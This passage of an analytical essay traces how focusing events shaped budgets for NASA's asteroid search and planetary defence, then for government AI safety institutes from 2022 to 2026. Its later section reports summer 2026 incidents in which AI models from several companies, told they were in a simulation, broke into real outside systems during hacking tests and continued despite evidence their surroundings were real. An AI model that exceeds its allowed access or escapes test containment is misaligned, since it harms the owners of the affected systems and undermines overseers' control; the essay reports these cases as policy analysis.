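| 2006 and 2007 | Under $4 million a year | Apophis alarm, December 2004; new law, 2005 |
| 2008 | $3.3 million | None comparable |
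| 2009 | $3.7 million | None comparable |

Spending roughly tripled between 1995 and 1998, but the increase was only about $2 million. American prices rose by nearly a third between 1998 and 2009, so NASA would have needed about $3.9 million in 2009 to match the search's 1998 budget. In real terms, the search had slightly less money in 2009 than in 1998, when Pilcher promised to maintain it.

### What the small budget achieved

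The survey did far better than Chapman had feared. NASA could not afford new telescopes, so it paid to refurbish old and little-used ones. The most productive project, LINEAR, used one-metre telescopes in New Mexico and detectors developed for the Air Force. By mid-1998, months after it started, LINEAR was discovering more than half of all the near-Earth objects found worldwide. These are asteroids and comets whose orbits pass close to Earth's.

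By January 2001 astronomers had found about half of the asteroids wider than one kilometre, according to a chronology from the International Astronomical Union. By October 2002 the count had passed 600, and Morrison told Congress that the survey had more than halved the risk of an unforeseen catastrophic impact. The National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) judged that by 2009 NASA was close to its 90 per cent goal. Landis and colleagues say that NASA reached the goal at the end of 2010, two years late.

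Some of this progress came from a lower estimate of the total. In 1998 astronomers thought there were about 2,000 of these asteroids, but by 2002 they put the number at 900 to 1,300. The 600 they had found were more than half of the total under the new estimate, but would have been less than a third under the old one. The Air Force also supplied technology and telescopes whose full cost does not appear in NASA's figures.

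The search was still very good value. If spending in the years without a published figure was similar to that in the years around them, NASA spent a little under $50 million from 1998 to 2010, less than Shoemaker's committee had asked for and about a sixth of the 1992 estimate. Huntress and his colleagues had been right that the country did not need to build the 1992 network, but they were wrong to treat this as a reason for doing so little, since a few million dollars a year was enough to make a large difference.

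### Apophis and a law without money

Success in finding the largest asteroids raised the question of whether to search for smaller ones, which could still destroy a city or a country. At a House hearing in October 2002, Edward Weiler, NASA's head of space science, called a wider search premature. He also argued that NASA should have no role in a ground-based one, because it was mainly a space-mission agency.

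Rohrabacher disagreed, and in June 2004 he introduced a bill to find asteroids as small as 100 metres wide, named after Brown, who had died in 1999. Congress did not pass it that year. That December, astronomers calculated that an asteroid later named Apophis, more than 300 metres wide, might hit the Earth in 2029. According to South Plains Astronomy's *Near-Earth Objects, History and Detection* (2021), the estimated chance reached 2.7 per cent before further observations reduced it to zero for 2029.

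In theory, Apophis was a much better opportunity than XF11. The headlines about XF11 had implied a chance of little more than 0.1 per cent, and Apophis was the kind of asteroid that the existing survey was not designed to find. Rohrabacher also had a bill ready, which he reintroduced in March 2005. His version would have authorised $20 million for each of 2006 and 2007, according to the House Committee on Science's *George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act* (2005). The committee cited recent press reports of close passes as a reason to act, but the bill predated the Apophis alarm, so the alarm can at most have helped it advance.

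In 2005, Congress enacted a version of it as part of a larger NASA law, which required NASA to find 90 per cent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020. But the law specified no funding for the search, and Dreier reports that the search budget stayed below $4 million a year for the next five years, less than NASA headquarters spent on staff travel.

The budget did not increase after this false alarm, although it had doubled after an earlier one with a far smaller chance of impact. The amount of money needed probably explains much of the difference. In 1998 NASA had to find about $1.5 million for a goal it had already adopted, under an official who wanted to expand the search. In 2005 supporters wanted about five times the existing budget for a goal that NASA's leadership had resisted. Congress could satisfy them by setting the goal and postponing the funding. NASA did not ask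 for a large increase until 2010, when, Dreier argues, it had begun to see asteroids as destinations for astronauts.

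## The Chelyabinsk meteor and the growth of planetary defence budgets, 2010 to 2026

At about 9.20 on the morning of 15 February 2013, a rock 18 metres wide exploded about 23 kilometres above the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. A rock that size weighs roughly 10,000 tonnes, and at about 19 kilometres a second it carried as much energy as 430,000 tonnes of TNT, or nearly thirty Hiroshima bombs. People went to their windows to see what had caused the flash, and a minute or two later the shock wave blew in the glass. About 1,500 people sought medical treatment, but nobody died. The regional governor put the damage at about 1 billion roubles, or $33 million, which was more than NASA spent on asteroids that year.

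No one detected the Chelyabinsk asteroid before it entered the atmosphere. It approached from the direction of the Sun, where telescopes on the ground cannot look, and was far smaller than the 140-metre objects that Congress had told NASA to find. By coincidence, astronomers were waiting that day for a different asteroid, discovered a year earlier, to pass within 28,000 kilometres of the Earth.

Chelyabinsk fits the definition of a focusing event much better than the comet impact on Jupiter did. It was sudden and rare, it hurt people, and people around the world saw dashboard-camera footage of it within hours. Politicians could no longer say that impacts hurt nobody. It also weakened the case for disregarding explosions of this size, as early search plans had done even for explosions up to twenty times as large.

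Congress held hearings within five weeks of the meteor. On 19 March, a member of the House science committee asked what NASA could do if it found a similar rock three weeks away from New York. Charles Bolden, NASA's administrator, told him to "pray", and added that the country had put off the work for decades. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing the next day, and the House committee held another in April.

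### Did the money follow the meteor?

People often credit the Chelyabinsk meteor with increasing spending on planetary defence, and NASA's budget seems at first to support this. NASA spent twice as much on asteroids in 2014 as in 2013, and almost eight times as much in 2019. Dreier compiled the figures below from NASA's budget documents.

| Fiscal year | Requested | Spent | Events and plans |
|---|---|---|---|
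| 2009 | $3.7 million | $3.7 million | |
| 2010 | $3.8 million | $5.8 million | |
| 2011 | $20.8 million | $7.8 million | First request under the plan to send astronauts to an asteroid |
| 2012 | $20.4 million | $20.4 million | |
| 2013 | $20.5 million | $20.5 million | Chelyabinsk, February 2013 |
| 2014 | $40.5 million | $40.5 million | Request tied to a plan to capture an asteroid |
| 2015 | $40 million | $40 million | First ordinary request drafted after the meteor |
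| 2016 | $50 million | $50 million | First $6.4 million for the DART deflection test |
| 2017 | $50 million | $60 million | DART receives $16.1 million |
| 2018 | $50 million | $76 million | DART receives $41 million |
| 2019 | $150 million | $157 million | DART receives $98 million |

The first large rise in spending, more than fivefold between 2009 and 2012, came before the meteor. NASA had been requesting about $20 million a year since early 2010. Spending fell short of that amount in 2011 because Congress funded the government through a continuing resolution, which left little room to quintuple the programme's budget.

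The doubling in 2014 looks more like a response to the meteor, but Dreier argues that the White House had settled its request for that year before the meteor struck. The request came out two months late, on 10 April 2013, so officials had eight weeks after the strike in which they could have added $20 million. Dreier cites no document that would rule this out. A late addition is still unlikely, because the extra money belonged to a larger plan for capturing an asteroid, which NASA had been working on since the previous year, and budget offices usually finish their decisions well before the documents are printed.

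The 2015 request is a better test of the meteor's effect because, under the normal budget calendar, it was the first that NASA could draft entirely after Chelyabinsk. NASA requested $40 million, slightly less than the year before. The next request was $10 million higher, but more than half of the increase was for the first work on DART. If the meteor changed NASA's spending plans, the effect was too small to detect in these figures.

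The meteor might still have made Congress more willing to approve the 2014 money. Congress funded the search in January 2014, eleven months after the explosion, even though many Republicans disliked the asteroid-capture plan and a House committee had voted to forbid it. This is some evidence that the search had supporters who didn't care about sending astronauts to an asteroid, although Congress had also given NASA all the money it requested for asteroid work in 2012 and 2013.

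### Asteroids as somewhere to go

The case for looking for asteroids was no stronger in 2010 than in 2005, when Congress set the 140-metre target, so Dreier looks to politics to explain the increase. In 2009 the Obama administration appointed a committee to review human spaceflight. The committee judged Constellation, the existing programme to return astronauts to the Moon, "unsustainable" and proposed a more flexible path that might include visiting an asteroid.

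The budget request for 2011, released a few months later, proposed cancelling Constellation and spending five times as much on finding asteroids, partly on the grounds that they "may be destinations and resources for our exploration of the solar system". Later in 2010 the president told NASA to send people to an asteroid by 2025.

NASA changed the plan in its 2014 budget request. A robotic spacecraft would now move a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon, where astronauts could visit it. NASA had not identified an asteroid of the right size in a convenient orbit, so it asked to double the search budget, again citing the crewed mission as a reason.

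The wording of these requests is weaker evidence than it may seem, since an agency asking for money will mention every purpose the money could serve. The 2011 request also cited the National Research Council's recent study of asteroid hazards, which explained what larger budgets could buy. Someone at NASA who cared about impacts could have used the astronaut plan to justify spending on them. The timing is more persuasive, because search spending had been flat for a decade, even after the Apophis alarm and a new law, and then NASA asked for two big increases in the same two years that it changed its plans for astronauts.

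### The laboratory that needed a mission

Between 2018 and 2019 NASA's spending on planetary defence rose again, by $81 million, of which $57 million was for the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART), a mission to hit an asteroid with a spacecraft and see how far it moved.

DART also gave the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland a planetary mission to manage. In 2017 the laboratory was finishing a probe to study the Sun and had no other planetary mission of its own. Dreier thinks this explains why Congress started funding DART in 2017 and 2018, before NASA had formally proposed it. Consistent with this, the table shows that Congress provided $10 million more than NASA requested for planetary defence in 2017 and $26 million more in 2018.

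The test went very well. On 26 September 2022 the spacecraft, which weighed a little over half a tonne, hit Dimorphos at about six kilometres a second. Dimorphos is about 160 metres wide and orbits a larger asteroid, so astronomers could measure the result from the ground by timing how often one body passed in front of the other. The impact shortened Dimorphos's orbit, which had taken just under twelve hours, by 33 minutes. It changed the asteroid's speed by about three millimetres a second, more than three times what the spacecraft's momentum alone could have done, because debris thrown backwards gave the asteroid an extra push.

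A change in speed of three millimetres a second shifts an asteroid by roughly 1,000 kilometres over ten years, but the Earth's radius is about 6,400 kilometres. Deflecting an asteroid this way therefore requires a bigger spacecraft, several spacecraft, or decades of warning, which only a survey can provide.

### Events, policy and money

Dreier concludes that planetary defence has grown when it served more immediate political needs, and expects this to continue. Put more generally, outside events produce policies, and money comes when an agency has a use for it. The record up to 2019 supports the claim about policies quite well. Close passes and impacts led to studies, hearings, targets and laws, most of which provided no money. In 2014, after Chelyabinsk, the House passed a bill that repeated the 140-metre target and called for a budget to meet it, but it never became law.

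The second half needs some amendment. Congress and a laboratory in Maryland got DART started, so the need that mattered in 2017 was not NASA's. The search budget also outlasted the plan to send astronauts to a captured asteroid, which the Trump administration dropped in 2017. Search spending, excluding DART, then fell from $43.9 million to $35 million, as one would expect if the plan had been supporting it, but it reached $59 million in 2019.

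NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope that will cost about $1.6 billion, is the largest single expense and fits Dreier's account least well, because it serves no plan for human spaceflight. Its official purpose is to meet the target Congress set in 2005. The telescope provides work for NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, so local interests may have helped secure its funding as well. But the 2005 law was also useful, even though the money took fifteen years to arrive. It eventually gave supporters a standard for judging NASA, much as the ten-year goal set after the comet impact had done in 1998.

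Chelyabinsk did little to shorten the wait for the NEO Surveyor space telescope. Amy Mainzer, who leads the project, and her colleagues had been proposing versions of it since the mid-2000s in NASA's competitions for planetary science missions. In January 2017, nearly four years after the meteor, NASA passed it over for two missions to study asteroids for their scientific interest.

The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) helps explain such decisions. NASA's science directorate exists to make discoveries, and many of the scientists who advise it would rather spend scarce money on that than on a public service such as planetary defence. A survey that successfully protects the public by establishing that no dangerous asteroid was found may still look dull as science. The telescope progressed only after planetary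 defence had its own budget line.

### What the meteor may have changed

In 2013 one NASA official ran the asteroid programme alone, and the agency had no formal procedure for telling the rest of the government that something was about to hit the Earth. NASA set up its Planetary Defense Coordination Office in January 2016, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General. Some accounts give the date as 2019, probably because they confuse the office with its budget. According to Dreier, NASA made planetary defence a major programme line in fiscal year 2018, and the first $150 million request came a year later.

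The meteor's connection to the office is indirect. In September 2014, nineteen months after the explosion, the inspector general criticised the one-man programme and recommended a formal one, and NASA officials used the recommendation to justify the new office. The auditors may well have had Chelyabinsk in mind, but they also had an obvious reason to examine the programme, because its budget had grown tenfold in five years with no increase in staff. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Assessing NASA's Strategy to Protect Earth from Hazardous Asteroids and Comets* attributes the budget growth to the 2005 law, which is hard to reconcile with the five years in which the law produced nothing.

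In late 2013 NASA also reactivated an infrared telescope that had been hibernating in orbit since 2011. Renamed NEOWISE, it discovered 215 near-Earth objects before NASA retired it in 2024. Reusing a telescope costs far less than building one, so an agency could do it quickly after a scare. But NASA said that it wanted to find targets for its astronauts as well as hazardous asteroids.

The clearest case for the meteor's influence is at the United Nations. Since 2001 a UN team had been working on how countries should share warnings of an impact and decide how to respond. The committee that would receive the team's recommendations was meeting in Vienna the week the meteor exploded. It endorsed them, and the General Assembly welcomed them that December. Two groups began work in 2014: the International Asteroid Warning Network, which connects observatories, and the Space Missions Planning Advisory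 Group, in which space agencies discuss how they would deflect an asteroid.

This looks like a textbook policy window, with a proposal already finished when the window opened. The delegates might have approved the recommendations anyway, since they were ready and no country had much reason to object. Governments also didn't need to find new money, because the members of both groups cover their own costs.

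Private donors did no better than governments. The B612 Foundation, a charity founded by astronauts and scientists, began trying in 2012 to raise about $450 million for a telescope to find asteroids. Despite the publicity Chelyabinsk gave its cause, it fell far short, and NASA ended its cooperation with the project in 2015.

### Russia and the rest of the world

If harm drives budgets, Russia should have responded most strongly. In March 2013, Russian astronomers asked their government for 58 billion roubles (about $1.9 billion at the time) over ten years to build a system for detecting dangerous objects. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Rogozin called for an international defence against such objects.

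Russia had a costed plan within a month of the meteor, but it does not appear to have funded anything on that scale. Oil prices fell in 2014, Western countries imposed sanctions after Russia seized Crimea, and by the time the government adopted its ten-year space plan in 2016, it had cut the original draft by more than half. The break with the West also ended some cooperation. A nuclear research agreement that the United States and Russia signed in September 2013 included asteroid defence, but Washington suspended that work the next year. The case shows that being hit and having a costed plan do not guarantee funding. It does not show that harm has no effect on spending, because the state of the Russian economy might have prevented funding whatever the proposal's merits.

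The European Space Agency (ESA) began a programme on hazards in space, including asteroids, in 2009, before the Chelyabinsk meteor. In May 2013 it opened a centre near Rome to coordinate work on near-Earth objects, which it had already planned before the meteor. In December 2016, less than four years after Chelyabinsk, ministers declined to fund a spacecraft that would have observed the impact of the American DART mission up close. In 2019 they approved a later version called Hera. By then the United States was committed to DART, and Europe could either take part or leave others to study the result. Hera cost about €360 million and launched in October 2024 to examine the asteroid that DART had hit.

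European ministers have since agreed to fund Ramses, a spacecraft that will meet Apophis before the asteroid's close pass by Earth in 2029. Japan is contributing to Ramses and supplied a camera for Hera. It has run an asteroid-tracking observatory since around 2000, and its space agency formed a planetary defence team in 2024. Japan's two asteroid sample-return missions were scientific, and it had planned both before the meteor.

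China announced in April 2022 that it would build an asteroid monitoring and defence system and carry out its own deflection test. It first hoped to fly the test around 2025 and now expects to fly it in 2027 at the earliest. The announcement came nine years after Chelyabinsk but only five months after the launch of DART. Competition with the United States explains that timing much better than Chelyabinsk does, although China has not published a budget that could be used to trace the decision.

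### The 2024 YR4 alarm

On 27 December 2024 a telescope in Chile discovered an asteroid about 60 metres wide, later named 2024 YR4, which had a small chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. The telescope belonged to ATLAS, a NASA-funded network designed to detect small objects days or weeks before impact. Its designers had published the idea in 2011, and NASA gave them $5 million in 2013 to start building the network.

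The estimated chance of impact passed 1 per cent in January 2025, which required NASA to notify the White House, Congress and other agencies, and the warning network to notify the UN. The rules dated from 2017, and NASA had never used them, according to *NASA's Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch* (2025). The chance peaked at about 3 per cent in February, slightly above the old record set by Apophis, and then fell to almost nothing as astronomers refined the orbit.

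The estimated probability of an asteroid impact often rises like this before it drops. Early observations leave a wide range of possible paths that includes the Earth. As the range narrows, the Earth takes up a larger share of it, so the probability rises until the range no longer includes the Earth. People who see the estimate rise for weeks and then drop may conclude that somebody made a mistake.

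At a House subcommittee hearing on 15 May 2025, both parties praised the programme. Republicans pointed out that 60 per cent of Americans surveyed in 2023 had named watching for asteroids as a top priority for NASA. Two weeks later the Trump administration published its full budget request for 2026, which would cut NASA's science budget by almost half but provide $304.2 million for planetary defence, slightly more than the $296.7 million of 2024.

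The asteroid 2024 YR4 probably wasn't the reason for this increase. NASA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary* (2025) assigns the whole increase to NEO Surveyor, which NASA had committed to building in 2022. Funding for everything else in the account, including the ground-based search that had found 2024 YR4, would fall from $41 million to $38 million. The same request proposed cancelling OSIRIS-APEX, a spacecraft already in flight that could study Apophis after its close pass. In Congress, some members cared about the subject and the alarm was only months old. Congress gave NEO Surveyor $300 million for 2026, $33.7 million more than the request, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. But it was also restoring most of NASA's science funding that year, by much larger percentages.

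### A telescope and very little else

NEO Surveyor should find asteroids much faster than telescopes on the ground can. Many asteroids reflect little visible light, but the Sun warms them and they glow in the infrared. The Earth's atmosphere blocks much of that glow, so the telescope has to be in space. Infrared also gives a better estimate of size, because in visible light a small bright asteroid can look like a large dark one. The telescope will also be able to look closer to the Sun, towards the part of the sky the Chelyabinsk rock came from.

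By April 2025 astronomers had found about 45 per cent of the near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide, up from 24 per cent in September 2014. NASA expects to reach the required 90 per cent after ten to twelve years of work with the telescope, compared with at least thirty years without it.

NASA's NEO Surveyor telescope needed $174.2 million in 2023, but the administration asked for only about $40 million and Congress provided $90 million. Mainly because of such shortfalls, the expected cost rose from about $1 billion to $1.6 billion, and the launch slipped from 2026 to no later than June 2028. The project has since made up some of the time and in 2025 was aiming to launch in late 2027. In October 2026 NASA (2026) announced that the sunshade, the largest part of the spacecraft, was ready.

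This one mission now makes up most of the planetary defence budget. The amounts below come from the 2026 request, and those for later years were projections.

| Fiscal year | NEO Surveyor | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, actual plan | $255.7 million | $41.0 million | $296.7 million |
| 2026, requested | $266.3 million | $38.0 million | $304.2 million |
| 2027, projected | $305.5 million | $40.8 million | $346.3 million |
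| 2028, projected | $37.1 million | $44.0 million | $81.0 million |
| 2029, projected | $33.1 million | $51.0 million | $84.1 million |
| 2030, projected | $33.0 million | $41.0 million | $74.0 million |

Nearly all of the projected fall from $346.3 million to $81 million comes from finishing the telescope. Spending on everything else would rise slightly in 2028. The reduced total would still be nearly four times what NASA spent on planetary defence in the year of the Chelyabinsk meteor, or more than twice as much after inflation. The projection doesn't include another mission. In 2025 NASA had no plans for one, though its scientific advisers wanted a spacecraft that could fly out quickly to inspect a threatening asteroid.

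The ground-based search is the more worrying part. NASA spent $40.5 million on it in 2014 and budgeted $41 million for 2025. Prices rose by more than a third over that period, so the search's funding lost about a quarter of its real value while the total planetary defence budget multiplied. The telescopes that NASA uses are on average more than 21 years old, and one leading survey needs to replace two of its cameras. Astronomers found nearly 500 of the larger near-Earth objects in 2014 but about 400 in 2024. Part of that decline could be due to bad weather or to astronomers having already found the objects that are easiest to find.

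Staffing has changed even less. The NASA Office of Inspector General found that, as of May 2025, one full-time civil servant oversaw the planetary defence office, just as one had overseen the programme in 2014. A contractor helped, and part-time staff brought the total to the equivalent of about three full-time people. Two internal reviews in 2023 had described the problem. NASA never released the first because the officials involved expected resistance from senior managers, and it took no action on the second. The budget grew because spacecraft are expensive, and hardly any of the money went to the office, which will have to make the case for future missions.

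The administration's request for 2027, published in April 2026, again proposed to cut NASA's science funding by 46 per cent. Planetary science would lose 26 per cent, according to the House Science Committee. The request kept funding for NEO Surveyor and two other missions close to launch. Dreier (2026), in *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*, notes that all three began under earlier administrations. The administration's request omits what NASA spent in previous years, so it is difficult to tell whether smaller programmes are gaining or losing.

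Congress has again resisted the proposed cuts. In May the House Appropriations Committee approved at least $283.7 million for NEO Surveyor and $20 million to continue OSIRIS-APEX, according to *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*. In November a Senate subcommittee recommended $7.43 billion for NASA's science, nearly twice the request (Smith, 2026, *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*). Neither chamber had passed its bill by then. A continuing resolution funds the government until 11 December 2026, and the final amounts are unsettled, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

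The next large focusing event will come on 13 April 2029, when the asteroid Apophis will pass about 32,000 kilometres from the Earth, close enough to see without a telescope. It won't hit. No earlier focusing event has come with so much notice. The first ordinary budget request that could respond to it will be the one for 2031, so anyone who wants to use the attention has until that request to prepare a proposal. In 2025 the inspector general found that the planetary defence office's long-range plans lacked the detail managers wanted before they would fund anything, and that managers had not told the office how much money to expect.

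## AI events from 2022 to December 2026 and the public money that followed

AI safety received public money much faster than planetary defence, which took decades to get a substantial budget. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and less than five months later the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on the kind of AI behind it. The United States set up a similar body in 2023, but Congress has never earmarked more than about $10 million a year for it.

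### ChatGPT and the warnings of 2023

ChatGPT, a chatbot anyone could try for free, showed the public what large language models could do. These are programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. ChatGPT's release fits the definition of a focusing event only loosely. It was sudden and everyone found out at once, but it did no visible harm, and many early users treated the chatbot as a marvel.

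Experts raised the alarm a few months later. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In early May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said he had left Google so he could speak freely about the dangers. On 30 May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Some researchers had worried about such risks for years, but governments had spent very little on them.

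The British government announced the funding on 24 April 2023 under the title *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt next generation of safe AI*, and ministers hoped that public services would benefit. By June the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was describing the same £100 million as money for AI safety, and saying it was more than any other government had dedicated to it. He chose Ian Hogarth, an investor who had published a newspaper essay in April urging AI companies to slow down, to chair the taskforce.

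ChatGPT and the March letter therefore came early enough to influence the sum, but the May statement came too late. The later warnings seem to have changed what the money was for. Sunak also wanted Britain to lead in technology, so his government would probably have spent something on language models in 2023 even if experts hadn't been worried. It's less likely that it would then have spent the money on testing them for dangerous abilities.

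### Two institutes with very different budgets

The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when Britain hosted an international summit on AI risks at Bletchley Park. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the government promised to maintain the institute's annual funding at its 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, provided that the institute could show it still needed the money. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 kept the institute. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and narrowed its purpose to threats such as weapons, cyber attacks and serious crime, dropping questions of bias and free speech.

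The institute also pays for research outside government. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for work on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. Part of the money came from other governments, companies and charities.

The American institute began with much less money. The Commerce Department announced it on 1 November 2023, two days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI, and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement laboratory. In March 2024, more than five months into the fiscal year, Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on it. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and that June his administration renamed the body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It still tests models, but its new purpose emphasizes national security, voluntary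 standards and helping American companies more than before.

Public funding hardly changed. The agreement on 2026 appropriations, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, required NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, with "up to $10,000,000" to expand its efforts through CAISI, the centre that tests the most advanced models. Because CAISI's amount had a maximum but no minimum, Congress protected the centre less than NIST's wider AI research.

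Funding for NIST's own laboratories fell from $857.2 million to $843.9 million in 2026, even though the agency's main research account rose by $392 million. Slides that NIST (2026) prepared for its advisers show that $405.3 million of the account was for outside projects chosen by members of Congress.

Britain's initial funding was more than ten times America's, even though its economy is far smaller, but the British sum covered more than one year. ChatGPT was released in both countries on the same day, and the same newspapers carried the warnings. A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can start a new programme largely on its own, while an American government needs Congress to agree. Sunak also took a personal interest and had a summit to prepare for.

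### The break-ins of summer 2026

On 2 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft of a broad AI law. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) gave CAISI its own section near the front. On 25 June the House science committee approved a separate Obernolte bill to put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Legal status would make it harder for a later administration to close the centre, though the bill was only an authorisation.

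Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during tests of their hacking ability. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment but still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

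Other companies reported similar incidents. Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems during a test, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google confirmed that its Gemini model had done the same to three companies, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). OpenAI disclosed that its agents had left a test environment and hacked other systems.

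These disclosures fit the definition of a focusing event better than ChatGPT did, because someone's real systems were broken into. But there was little for the public to see, and the companies chose when and how to disclose the break-ins, a choice the owner of a grounded tanker doesn't have. As with Three Mile Island, the facts also supported two readings. People who thought the danger was exaggerated could point to a badly configured test, which better procedures would fix. Others could point out that several companies had made similar mistakes within months, and that the models had continued despite evidence that they should stop.

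### Promises, bills and investigations

The US government's main response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that Trump and the leading AI developers signed on 29 September. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). On 3 December the White House set deadlines for carrying out the accord. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

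The companies will presumably pay for the teams and auditors, as chemical manufacturers paid for most of the switch away from CFCs. Unlike the accord, though, the Montreal Protocol was binding and governments could enforce it. No new federal money seems to have come with the accord, so any official who wants to check the auditors' work will have to use existing budgets.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). A new department would be expensive, but the bill has not passed and will expire when this Congress ends in January. Casar has said that a narrower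 ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress.

By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, and on 4 December Bloomberg reported that it planned to open formal investigations of both, perhaps within the month. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some lawyers think that a research exemption puts this kind of testing outside the act, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

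The Commission's power to enforce these rules began on 2 August 2026, three days after Anthropic's first disclosure. The timing was a coincidence, as the EU had fixed the date in 2024. The incidents gave officials something to investigate with their new powers, but no new EU money for testing AI appears to have followed. The Commission had set up its AI Office in 2024 largely by reassigning staff and funds from existing programmes.

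### Britain's October budget

Britain is the only one of the three where a substantial sum followed the summer's disclosures. On 12 October, ministers began planning for serious incidents involving AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision), according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). They also said they would look at how companies could report near misses, and would consider using a cyber security bill already before Parliament to deal with AI systems that escape human oversight.

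The sums followed on 24 October, four days before the Budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) listed four programmes under security:

- £165 million for biosecurity, of which £100 million is for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats
- £120 million more for the AI Security Institute
- £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure
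- £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield", including £25 million for British companies to develop defensive tools

In the Budget, the chancellor, John Healey, added a National Agentic Security Unit to detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their controls. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) puts the unit's funding at £40 million and also mentions £24 million for the cyber security of hospitals, schools and local authorities. The protective measures total £479 million, about two-thirds of a package of just over £700 million.

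Much less of the money is for work on AI systems themselves. The institute and the new unit will share £160 million. Most of the rest will go toward protecting people and computers from biological and cyber attacks, which would be sensible even if no model had ever left a test environment. Some of this spending also counts as AI adoption, because the government will buy or build AI tools to provide that protection.

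All of this came after the incidents, and the new unit's task matches them so closely that it is hard to imagine ministers creating it without them. The other programmes are less closely linked to the incidents. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported the package amid rising concern over the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. But the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, gave a broader reason on 12 October in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). He said that the public had heard "extraordinary predictions" in recent weeks from AI companies and their employees, and was right to expect the government to take such warnings seriously.

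The politics had shifted too. This was Healey's first Budget, and the prime minister had given the AI minister a seat at the cabinet table and planned to make AI a central theme of Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. The cyber programmes built on two pilots that had already helped find and fix more than 1,000 possible weaknesses in government systems. A chancellor who wanted to look serious about AI therefore had several projects ready to expand. The incidents probably account for the £40 million unit and helped the institute get its £120 million, but they have least to do with the biosecurity money.

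The institute's existence must have helped as well. Narayan recalled in his speech that Parliament's early laws on child labour achieved little until 1833, when it created an inspectorate that began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. The institute now has more than a hundred technical experts. Ministers who wanted to respond quickly could give money to people already doing the work, as American agencies did when they sent scientists to study the ozone hole in 1986.

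OpenAI and Anthropic will give the biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. This figure is not really comparable with the £100 million in public money, because the companies set the price of their own models and supplying the credits may cost them much less than £200 million. The arrangement also makes a public laboratory partly dependent on companies whose models another public body has to test.

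A British Budget is still a plan, but it is more reliable than an American president's request, because a government that controls the Commons can normally expect Parliament to approve its spending. The £120 million would add £40 million a year to the institute's budget if spread over three years, but only £24 million a year if spread over five.

### Protection and building compared

The next table converts these sums to dollars at the October 2026 exchange rate and roughly adjusts the older ones for inflation. The rows cover different numbers of years, so they indicate the scale of spending, not the annual amount.

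| Decision | Original sum | In late-2026 dollars | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| British taskforce, April 2023 | £100 million | about $150 million | Building and adopting AI at first, then testing it |
| American institute, fiscal year 2024 | Up to $10 million | about $11 million | Testing and standards |
| CAISI, fiscal year 2026 | Up to $10 million | about $10 million | Testing and standards |
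| AI for American science, July 2026 | $5 billion | $5 billion | Using AI in research |
| AI Security Institute, October 2026 | £120 million extra | $161 million | Testing AI |
| National Agentic Security Unit, October 2026 | £40 million | about $54 million | Responding to AI agents outside their controls |
| Other British cyber and biological defence, October 2026 | £319 million | about $430 million | Protection, partly by using AI |
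| Sovereign AI Fund, October 2026 | £60 million extra | about $80 million | Investing in British AI companies |

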